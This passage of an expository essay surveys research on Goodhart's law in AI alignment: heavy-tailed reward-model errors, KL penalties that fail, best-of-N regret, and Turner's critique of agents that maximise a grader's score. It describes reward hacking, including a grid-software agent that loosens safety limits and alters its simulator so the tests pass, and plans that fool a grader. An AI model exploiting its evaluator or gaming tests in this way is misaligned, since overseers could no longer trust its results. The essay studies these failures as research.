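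The logarithm makes V unusually sensitive to neglect, so the exact figures don't carry over to other cases. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found a more general result about "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every feature that raises V but may exchange one feature for another at the wrong rate. Maximising such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. The optimiser will therefore not waste resources, but it may choose a bad point on the frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that for any point on the frontier, however bad, some tradeoff proxy ranks it highest.

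In Neth's example, V is never below 4.25 on the frontier. A wrong exchange rate between happiness and beauty can therefore do as much harm as leaving beauty out, but no more, and people who started at (2, 2) would gain from even the worst tradeoff proxy. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that manages a restaurant's budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a bad enough exchange rate, it would serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

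Including every part of human values therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on the worst outcome on the frontier. Wrong weights are a manageable problem if even that outcome is tolerable, but they can be nearly as dangerous as leaving a value out if the frontier includes states in which something essential has almost disappeared.

### Small errors anywhere

A value model could also be right about almost everything and badly wrong about a few isolated cases. Cross and colleagues model this possibility with a test that researchers apply before they deploy an AI system. The system passes if its value model, U, differs from the true values, V, in at most a fraction β of all possible states. They call U catastrophic if every optimiser that maximises it, from any starting point, drives the average V to its minimum as the optimiser becomes more powerful.

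They illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches. Scores run from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best.

| Setting of the switches | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

U is right about three of the four settings, but an agent that maximises it will make the trains collide. A weaker optimiser will do so only some of the time. Cross and colleagues describe one type that multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(kU), where k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent when k is 0, 53 per cent when k is 5, 70 per cent when k is 10 and 99 per cent when k is 50.

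Their theorem for worlds with a finite number of states generalises the example. If people regard no state as perfect (V is always below 1), a catastrophic U can pass any test that allows it to be wrong about even one state. The number of states grows quickly, so a test that allows no errors soon becomes impractical. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, so researchers would need to ensure an error rate below one in a million.

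The requirement is much looser if people regard many states as perfect. A catastrophic U must then underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one, because otherwise some optimiser could choose a perfect state. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic U must make at least 101 errors (assuming that V takes at least three different values), so any test with β below 10.1 per cent excludes every catastrophic U. Excluding them doesn't rule out disaster, however. If U gives a score of 1 to both a perfect state and a disaster, it isn't catastrophic under this definition, but an optimiser could still choose the disaster.

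For worlds that vary continuously, no test of this kind can rule out every catastrophic U. Cross and colleagues describe each state by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. U passes the test if the probability that it differs from V by more than α is less than β. They prove that for any V and any positive α and β, some catastrophic U passes.

The proof builds such a U by making small changes to V. It first lowers the highest scores and raises the lowest ones slightly, so that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. It then adds a thin spike at the worst possible state, where the score rises to exactly 1, and a thin dip to 0 somewhere else. The first step changes no score by more than α, and the spike and dip can be thin enough that their combined probability is below β. But the worst possible state now has the highest score, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser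 will choose it.

When a state has many dimensions, a region can be wide in every dimension and still have a tiny probability. With 20 dimensions and uniform sampling, a block that covers half the range of every dimension occupies less than a millionth of the space. A test could draw thousands of random states without any of them falling in the block.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic value models exist, but not that training produces them. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know which functions training tends to produce, for instance whether it favours simple ones. Until then, the theorem is a good reason not to treat a low error rate as a guarantee, though it gives little reason to expect disaster.

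It also matters what "small errors" means. The errors in these proofs are rare but very large. Errors that are small everywhere do little damage. Suppose U never differs from V by more than ε, and let a be the option with the highest U and b the option with the highest V. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

Human values are not so fragile that any slight error in modelling them is catastrophic. If a value model is wrong by at most ε about every state, the state the optimiser chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, however hard it searches. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that is wrong by 0.01 about every state therefore leads to a loss of at most 0.02. But a model that is wrong about only one state in a million can lead to a loss of 1 if it badly overrates that state.

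### How much information a safe value model needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to addressing the question of likelihood. They calculate how much information about V a proxy must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise that proxy. Their result concerns the agent's average performance, so it doesn't depend on a specially constructed bad case.

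In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer fixes U in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and maximises U. Both U and V depend only on outcomes, and V ranges from −1 to 1. Incompetence is fairly safe in this model, since a robot that acts at random will probably just fall over. A highly competent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal is far more dangerous, since it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the levels these two robots achieve.

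Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. They think there are far too many such failures to list and correct in advance.

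To keep average performance at or above the threshold, they prove, U must contain at least this many bits of information about V:

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here t is the threshold. The baseline b is the average performance of a capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that performance. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

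The factor 1/p has the largest effect. U must identify more than one good outcome because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a thousand groups, and the agent can choose only from one of them. It will choose the outcome U ranks highest in that group. For this choice to be good on average, the top-ranked outcomes from all thousand groups must be good on average, and each group adds to the information required.

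Marklund and colleagues don't estimate these quantities for any real system, but trial values show the rough scale. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the part in square brackets is 2.33 bits and the total is about 2.3 million bits. A human comparison between two options conveys at most one bit, because it has only two possible answers. The designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, and more if the annotators were inconsistent or the answers were predictable. An attainability of one in a billion would raise the minimum to 2.3 billion.

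Collecting a few million comparisons would be expensive but possible, so the argument works only if outcomes are very hard to attain. Marklund and colleagues think they often are. In the coding example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and any specific record is extremely unlikely. However, a reward model is built on a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and anything this writing reveals about V counts towards the total along with the comparisons.

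The more serious weakness is that the theorem assumes, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. An agent that learned it would be terrible to poison one town's water supply would then learn nothing about poisoning the next town's. This rules out most generalisation, yet developers build value models because they expect them to generalise from examples to new cases.

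Marklund and colleagues respond with a theorem that allows an extreme form of generalisation. All outcomes fall into known groups, and V is the same for every outcome within a group but independent between groups. One example therefore gives V for its whole group but no information about any other group. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent could bring about at least one outcome in a given group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than before, because similar outcomes may always be possible or impossible together.

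That is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. If "everyone in the town stays healthy" were a single group, a capable agent could probably bring about some version of it in most circumstances, even if any exact version were almost impossible. With the same threshold and baseline as before, an attainability of one in a hundred would require only about 233 bits, and one half would require fewer than 5.

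Real moral judgements seem to involve a mixture of broad and narrow groups. "Cruelty" covers many kinds of action, and someone who understands why theft is wrong has also learned something about fraud, a connection ruled out by the theorem's assumption that groups are independent. But a small detail can reverse a judgement, such as whether a surgeon has consent for an operation. Even a bound of 5 bits wouldn't show that 5 bits are enough, because the theorem gives only a minimum. The theorem also applies only to an agent that maximises U without restraint, and Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a sufficiently constrained agent can benefit from a proxy containing very little information.

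## The view that the damage depends on the tails of the error

A proof that catastrophic value models exist doesn't show how often optimising a flawed proxy goes wrong. Some researchers think this depends on how the error, X = U − V, is distributed, and above all on its tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. On this view, optimising a flawed proxy can be harmless, useless or disastrous, and the average size of the errors isn't enough to predict which.

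An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Human height is light-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably very tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. The learned model's score for an action is also a sum, U = V + X, where V is the action's true value and X is the error. A very high score may therefore reflect a good action with some positive error or an ordinary action with an enormous one.

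### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and X are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. An action with score u and true value v must have an error of u − v. The relative probability of each v is therefore the product of two bell curves:

exp(−v² / 2var(V)) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2var(X))

This product is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives v/var(V) = (u − v)/var(X), and therefore

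average V given U = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimiser's curse shrinks estimates by the same factor. When the true value and the error have equal variances, the factor is one half, so a score of 4 means an expected true value of 2. If both variances are 1, a true value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 4, because a normal distribution makes one extreme deviation much rarer than two moderate ones.

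Half of every extra point of score is then a real gain in V, however far selection goes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if X is independent of V and its tail falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, then selecting for ever higher U raises the average V without limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In this case V is still normal with a variance of 1, and only the shape of the error changes. Its density is now 2/(π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The error's variance is still 1, but for large errors the density falls only as 1/x⁴.

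| Score U | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

Up to a score of 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is a slightly better guide, because most of its errors are smaller. At higher scores, V falls back towards zero, the average for all actions.

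To see why, take an action with a score of 20 and compare two explanations of it:

1. If V is 0, the error must be 20. If V is 2, the error need only be 18.
2. An action with V = 2 is about 7.4 times rarer than one with V = 0.
3. With normal errors, an error of 18 is about e^38 times as likely as one of 20. This far outweighs the rarity of V = 2, so a high score is strong evidence of a high V.
4. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 18 is only 1.5 times as likely as one of 20. This doesn't make up for the rarity of V = 2, so the action is probably an ordinary one.

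At a score of 100, an error of 98 is only 1.08 times as likely as an error of 100, so the score provides almost no information about V.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever V and X are independent, X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. They call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when U rises without limit while V ends up no higher than it was without optimisation. The name is a little misleading, because in this result the optimiser does no worse than the unoptimised system. People lose the benefit that milder selection would have brought. Yudkowsky's prediction that strong optimisation leads to terrible outcomes needs a further assumption about where the errors fall.

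### When optimisation is useless and when it is harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between U and V among the highest-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when this correlation falls to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and "strong" when it becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm.

The difference comes from how far errors overshoot a threshold. Suppose V lies between 0 and 1 and a system accepts only actions that score at least 3. A worthless action (V = 0) needs an error of at least 3, and the best action (V = 1) needs an error of at least 2. If the error follows a power law whose density falls as the fourth power, errors above a threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. The accepted worthless actions therefore score 4.5 on average, and the accepted best actions score 4. Raising the threshold removes a larger share of the best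 actions than of the worthless ones.

If the error is exponentially distributed, the average overshoot is the same at every threshold, so the scores of the accepted actions carry no information about V. The average overshoot shrinks as the threshold rises if the error is normally distributed, and the better accepted actions still score higher on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for bounded V and power-law errors. If U and V have a correlation of ρ before optimisation, selecting a fraction of the options smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half of the options. For 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their approximate formula would allow selection down to about the top one in 50 billion at a correlation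 of 0.99.

These figures also depend on the tail of V. In one of their examples, both V and the error follow power laws, with the error's tail heavier, and the harm doesn't begin until selection reaches about the top one in 4 million. If V has the heavier tail, U remains an excellent guide at any level of selection. A charity evaluator could be in this position if a few projects did thousands of times as much good as the rest and its errors were never that extreme.

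With normal errors, the correlation slowly approaches zero even though V keeps rising, so a falling correlation isn't always a bad sign. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign" and reserve "strong" for cases in which V falls all the way to its minimum.

### Why a KL penalty may fail

Developers hope that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning will keep the trained system where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail to do this when the starting system's scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy (a rule for choosing outputs) reaches that score within that limit.

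The policy behaves exactly like the starting system most of the time, but with probability 1/t it produces an output with an error above t, which raises the average score by at least 1. If the starting system produces such outputs with probability p, the KL divergence is roughly (1/t) × ln(1/(tp)). The table gives the divergence for the two error distributions used above.

| Size of error exploited | How often | KL, heavy-tailed error (nats) | KL, normal error (nats) |
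|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.52 | 5 |
| Above 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 500 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can make its exploits rarer and more extreme until the penalty almost vanishes, while the gain in U stays the same. V hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before 999 times in 1,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the penalty keeps growing as the exploits become rarer and more extreme.

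The theorem applies to language models and doesn't require V and X to be independent. But it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty may well let both the score and the divergence grow, in which case V could rise too. They think the bad outcome is likely if developers hold the divergence at a fixed value. A reward with an upper limit would stop U from being inflated without limit, but it wouldn't rule out over-optimisation. In Gans's example with three replies, all the scores lie between 0 and 1, and strong optimisation still ends with the worst reply.

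This trick doesn't work with best-of-n sampling, because that makes no output more than n times as likely as before. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much best-of-n sampling can inflate U for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The limit applies only to U, so selecting the best of a very large sample can still bring V back down to the average, as in the earlier table of scores.

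### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

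Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable that a chatbot producing it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from its original behaviour, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward at the same divergence by favouring ordinary high-scoring replies, so this was not the exploit that the theorem describes, in which a small divergence yields a large reward.

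This evidence is reassuring but limited. The tests measured the tail of U, not the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U makes a light-tailed error likely, since any heavy tails in V and X would have to cancel out for U to be light-tailed. But 16,000 samples give little evidence about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

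If errors were light-tailed and independent of V, optimisation should keep raising V, yet Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V, although they allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the open reward models.

Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, and trained a small language model on the result with a KL penalty. A stronger reward model stood in for V. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the score it was trained on generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The two scores diverged much more clearly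 than with the original rewards.

The transformation preserves the order of the replies, so best-of-n would have chosen the same ones without it. The added damage came entirely from the spacing of the scores. In reinforcement learning, a few enormous rewards can dominate the updates even if the ranking is no worse.

In a second experiment, they trained a language model to find token sequences that exploit a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Under a KL penalty, the rewards now had a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The heavy tail appeared without any transformation of the scores, so a light tail on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a light tail on the text an optimiser produces. But the setup was unusually favourable to the optimiser, because the reward model received the raw tokens without the prompt.

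### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually judge a value model by its average error on data like its training data. This average gives little information about the tail of the error. The two distributions in the first table, for example, have the same mean squared error but different tails. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how much harm a model with a low average error can do. They measure harm by regret, which is how far the true value of the chosen reply falls short of what a good alternative policy would achieve.

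Suppose a value model overrates one output in every N by d and is right about the rest. Its mean squared error is then d²/N. If the root-mean-square error measured in testing is ε, d could be as large as ε√N. When N is large, best-of-N sampling draws at least one overrated output about 63 per cent of the time, and may well choose it because the model overrates it.

| Samples drawn (N) | Possible overrating if ε = 0.01 |
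|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with a typical error of 0.01 could therefore rate the worst possible reply as perfect, if such replies occur only once in 10,000 outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases regret does grow roughly as ε√N. In one of their experiments, on school-level maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

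Better algorithms can't remove the problem completely. For any method of choosing a reply, Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret is at least a quarter of ε√C, where C measures how much more often the good alternative policy gives its replies than the starting system does. If the starting system rarely gives the best replies, the value model can score them very inaccurately and still have a small average error.

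These are worst cases, and a low average error is still useful. If C stays the same and N is well chosen, the guaranteed limit on regret shrinks towards zero as ε does. But developers may not know how large to make N, especially since the right value can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring results for light tails assume that errors are independent of V, which is doubtful for moral judgements. A value model may systematically overrate certain kinds of bad action, or make most of its mistakes in situations unlike its training examples.

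Simple correlation turns out to be a fairly minor problem. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that under strong selection the average V grows in proportion to U, with the factor

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c)

If V varies more than the error does, this factor is always positive. It is negative only if c is below −var(V), and then U and V are negatively correlated even before optimisation, so ordinary testing would reveal that the proxy was useless.

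The danger is greater if the spread or tail of the error changes with V, because an optimiser then favours whatever kind of action has the most extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but has a heavier tail at lower levels. Optimising U then drives V down without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur at low values of V, and V falls to its minimum. V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail is not a reliable sign of safety once errors depend on V.

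Light-tailed errors can also stop V from rising. Kwa and colleagues imagine a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad actions but has normally distributed errors for middling ones, those with V between −1 and 1. Under strong selection, almost every selected action is an overrated middling one. They say the average V tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling actions. Either way, the optimiser selects mediocre actions even though far better ones exist and the proxy scores them correctly.

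### Errors in unfamiliar situations

The idea that value models fail mainly on unfamiliar inputs is old. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) warned that learned models usually give meaningful predictions only for inputs like their training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as this kind of distribution shift. Its method periodically retrains the reward model during optimisation, with more weight on examples typical of the system's current outputs. This substantially improved results in summarisation and chat, which suggests that unfamiliarity causes at least part of the problem.

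A small model shows how much damage this could do without heavy tails in the technical sense. Suppose 99 per cent of actions are familiar and 1 per cent are unfamiliar. V averages 0 for familiar actions and −2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar actions and 4 for unfamiliar ones. Within each group, V and the errors are normally distributed and independent.

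| Score U | Share of unfamiliar actions at this score | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 36% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 93% | −1.2 |
| 6 | 99.9% | −1.5 |

Over all actions, U and V have a correlation of about 0.85, so this proxy would look good in testing. About one action in 2,200 scores 5 or more, so a search through a few thousand actions is enough to reach the harmful region. With enough further selection, V would rise again, as the theorems for light tails predict. But V wouldn't get back to zero until the score reached 32, and fewer than one action in a million billion would score that high. Theorems about the limit of infinite selection can therefore be a poor guide to what a real optimiser will do.

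As in Yudkowsky's example with ten actions, the harm depends on assuming that the actions with the noisiest scores are worse. If unfamiliar actions were as good on average as familiar ones, V would fall back to about 0.4 at a score of 5 or 6 but not become negative.

### Whether harm is the default

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the weak and strong regimes to argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They argue that nobody can write down V exactly, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance or predict when further optimisation becomes harmful. A proxy for complex human preferences also leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. They conclude that the strong regime is a "plausible default".

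The first part of this argument supports caution more than a prediction of harm. Not knowing whether a tail is heavy isn't evidence that it is. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that the results they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. Their point about unconstrained behaviour is a better reason to expect trouble, but it concerns what a proxy leaves out and doesn't establish how common extreme errors are.

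Developers can also learn something about the error without a formula for V. They can ask people to rate the highest-scoring outputs as optimisation proceeds and check whether the ratings still rise with U. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* notes that over-optimisation is hard to detect during training without fresh human labels of this kind. Such checks would catch the collapse in the model of unfamiliar actions if people could recognise those actions as bad, but they would miss any error that the raters share with the value model.

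## The view that the fault lies in agents built to maximise a grader's score

The arguments so far concern how much harm the errors in U will do when a system searches for high scores under U. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022, at first with Garrett Baker, that the earlier mistake is building any agent whose aim is to get high scores from an evaluator, whatever the evaluator is supposed to measure.

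Turner imagines an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Developers might try to build a good grader and then train the actor to seek high grades. Turner objects that a perfectly trained actor would care about grades and not about diamonds. Suppose an honest plan would make 1,000 diamonds and gets a grade of 1,000, while another plan would make none but contains something so persuasive that the grader gives it a million. The actor has a reason to prefer the second plan that an agent that cared about diamonds would not have, and more capable actors will be better at finding such plans.

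Turner calls this design grader-optimisation. He later clarified that the term covers only agents that optimise mainly or only the grader's output. A person would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. The term doesn't cover someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

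The grader could be a mathematical function rather than a physical device that the agent could tamper with. It could also be the answer to a question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. The agent could exploit this grader even though Einstein is dead, because it only needs a plan that would have fooled him.

In his fragility argument, Yudkowsky blames the complexity of human values, but Turner expects the same failure with simple goals. He thinks a superintelligent actor with a large choice of real-world plans would also fool a grader that scored it on planting flowers, petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses. He also doesn't think the problem is that grades are a slightly inaccurate proxy. Two people who are fanatical about diamonds might disagree about whether pink or white stones are better, yet both would make diamonds if they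 became superintelligent. Turner expects that an AI devoted to evaluations of diamonds would not make them. However, this comparison assumes that both people already love diamonds, and it leaves open how an AI would come to love them.

### The number of possible plans

An agent that can take b actions at each step has b^T possible plans with T steps. The table assumes ten possible actions per step and a grader that badly overrates one plan in a trillion.

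| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Badly overrated plans |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | probably none |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 1 |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 100 million |
| 30 | 10^30 | about 10^18 |

A test on a billion randomly chosen 20-step plans would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an overrated one. An agent that graded every 20-step plan would find all 100 million overrated plans, and it would choose a good plan only if that plan outscored all of them. Longer plans might be overrated less often, but the overrated share would have to fall tenfold with each extra step to keep the number of overrated plans constant.

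Turner argues that if developers add a rule giving suspicious plans the lowest possible grade, the rule becomes part of the grader, which must still be right about every plan the actor might propose. He accepts that a grader would be perfectly safe if it gave 1 to a single harmless plan, such as sitting in a chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and 0 to everything else. The problem arises when developers want the AI to find good plans that they could not have specified themselves. It should be mild for an agent with only a few possible actions, though Turner thinks that actions as rich as three paragraphs of English would already give a clever agent ways to fool its grader.

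Choosing at random among the plans with the top grade might not help either. Suppose plans have 50 steps, with ten possible actions at each, and an actor could either persuade the grader directly by taking 40 particular steps or spend 30 particular steps building a second AI that does the persuading. The remaining steps can be anything, so 10^10 plans begin with the direct method and 10^20 begin by building the second AI. A random choice between these plans would almost always create the second AI, which might be far more dangerous. But for the same reason, a random choice would favour an honest plan if that were the shortest way to a top grade. Turner accepts that some good plans may reach the maximum when grades have an upper limit, although he expects many bad ones to reach it too.

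### A child who values hard work

Turner's alternative is an agent that holds the value itself. He explains the difference with the example of a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care above all about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy the evaluation-child and the second the value-child.

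At first both boys do their schoolwork. The evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his mental model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he discovers its quirks. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, and he starts to work a little less. Much later he finds that if he writes some strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He has no reason to dismiss this as an error, because he wants a high rating. The value-child wouldn't bother with the blackboard, because he cares about working hard and scribbling isn't hard work.

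Some readers doubted that a mind like the value-child's was possible, so Turner wrote a speculative account of his first day at school:

1. His friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays with them he will daydream in his maths class and learn less.
2. Because he values working hard, he looks for the cause of the expected daydreaming and identifies the conversation.
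3. He thinks of a way to leave. He asks a classmate about problem 3 of the maths homework and walks away.

Most of this happens unconsciously, and the boy may notice only that he wants an excuse to go. He judges possible actions by how they affect his work, but he never searches for the plan he would rate as the most hard-working.

The value-child can still make terrible mistakes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that the boy might read about neurosurgery, decide that an operation would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to perform it, with fatal results. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he claims that the value-child may make such errors by accident, whereas the evaluation-child searches for them.

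### Values that are not robust

Turner also claims that an agent's values don't have to give the right answer for every possible plan. In a theory he developed with Quintin Pope, past rewards build up influences on an agent's decisions. These influences, which they call "shards", are the agent's values. A fondness for sweets might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for sweets when they are in view or planning to get some when hungry. Someone who lost one of these habits would still like sweets. Similarly, a pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school.

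When an agent maximises a grader's score, the grader has much less room for error, because one overrated plan can determine what the agent does. The value-child's judgement only needs to be good enough for the plans he considers, and Turner says he himself usually considers three at most. If one ordinary plan in a million would badly mislead the boy, considering three plans gives him a risk of about three in a million, whereas a search through a billion such plans would meet about a thousand misleading ones.

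An agent that understands its own weaknesses can reduce the risk further. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, he will stay away and try to change. An AI that valued diamonds could treat dangerous lines of thought similarly. It might predict that imagining a hostile superintelligence in detail would persuade it to build one, which would lead to fewer diamonds. It would then choose to think about better ways of making diamonds instead. One commenter observed that an agent running an exhaustive search predicts the result of carrying out each plan, but never the result of choosing plans by exhaustive search. If it did, it would foresee that the winning plan was likely to be one that fooled it.

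Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that people already think roughly this way and still fall for cults and crazy ideologies. Turner pointed out that other people often design such ideas to win converts. Dai replied that many also come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as that society does. If each plan carries the same one-in-a-million risk of being misleading, a million people who each consider three plans have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one misleading plan. Considering few plans at a time therefore protects an agent much better in a single decision than over many decisions.

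Self-knowledge protects an agent only against what it regards as errors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the agent itself decides which inputs are adversarial. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, but the AI's concept of a diamond also includes some cheap crystal. The AI would see mass-producing the crystal as a brilliant way to make diamonds and would have no reason to avoid it, while the programmer would see it as exploiting an error. Byrnes argued that this conflict exists in both of Turner's designs and seems to disappear from the second only because its description leaves out the programmer.

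Byrnes also thought that Turner was really objecting to graders that are simple and never updated. After they talked further, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the clarification about what counts as a grader-optimiser. His proposal still has the limit shown by the crystal example. An agent that protects its own values from corruption will protect mistaken values just as carefully.

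### Where the few plans come from

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that Turner had found an important problem for systems that search a huge space of plans and carry out the one with the highest score. He disagreed that this was a reason to abandon the design, because he thought the alternative had a similar problem.

To be useful, an advanced AI must produce plans that are far better than random ones, so something has to select them. Even if an agent considers only three plans, some process must have produced those three, and that process can involve far more selection than the agent's final choice. Measured by the KL divergence used earlier, choosing the best of three plans adds at most about 0.4 nats of selection. But if training has shaped the agent's habits of thought so that it only thinks of plans from the top millionth of some ranking, those habits already represent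 13.8 nats. If the ranking was wrong about what people want, it may have favoured bad plans before the agent compares its three options.

Shah also argued that trying to instil a value can go wrong, just as trying to build a grader can. The mother might produce an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward an AI for showing them, and so teach it to value pictures. Or they might reward it whenever it thinks about making pretty, transparent rocks, because those thoughts happen to lead to diamonds. An AI trained that way might fill the universe with clear quartz once it became powerful.

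Turner answered that values needn't be perfect, since an agent that lost one of the habits behind its love of diamonds would still make diamonds. Shah did not dispute this, but he worried that an agent might acquire the wrong value altogether. He noted that on Turner's own account, an agent's values direct its optimisation. An AI that valued quartz would therefore pursue it with all its intelligence. The example of the sweets shows that a value can survive the loss of some of its parts, but not that training will produce the intended value.

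### How an agent thinks and how training shapes it

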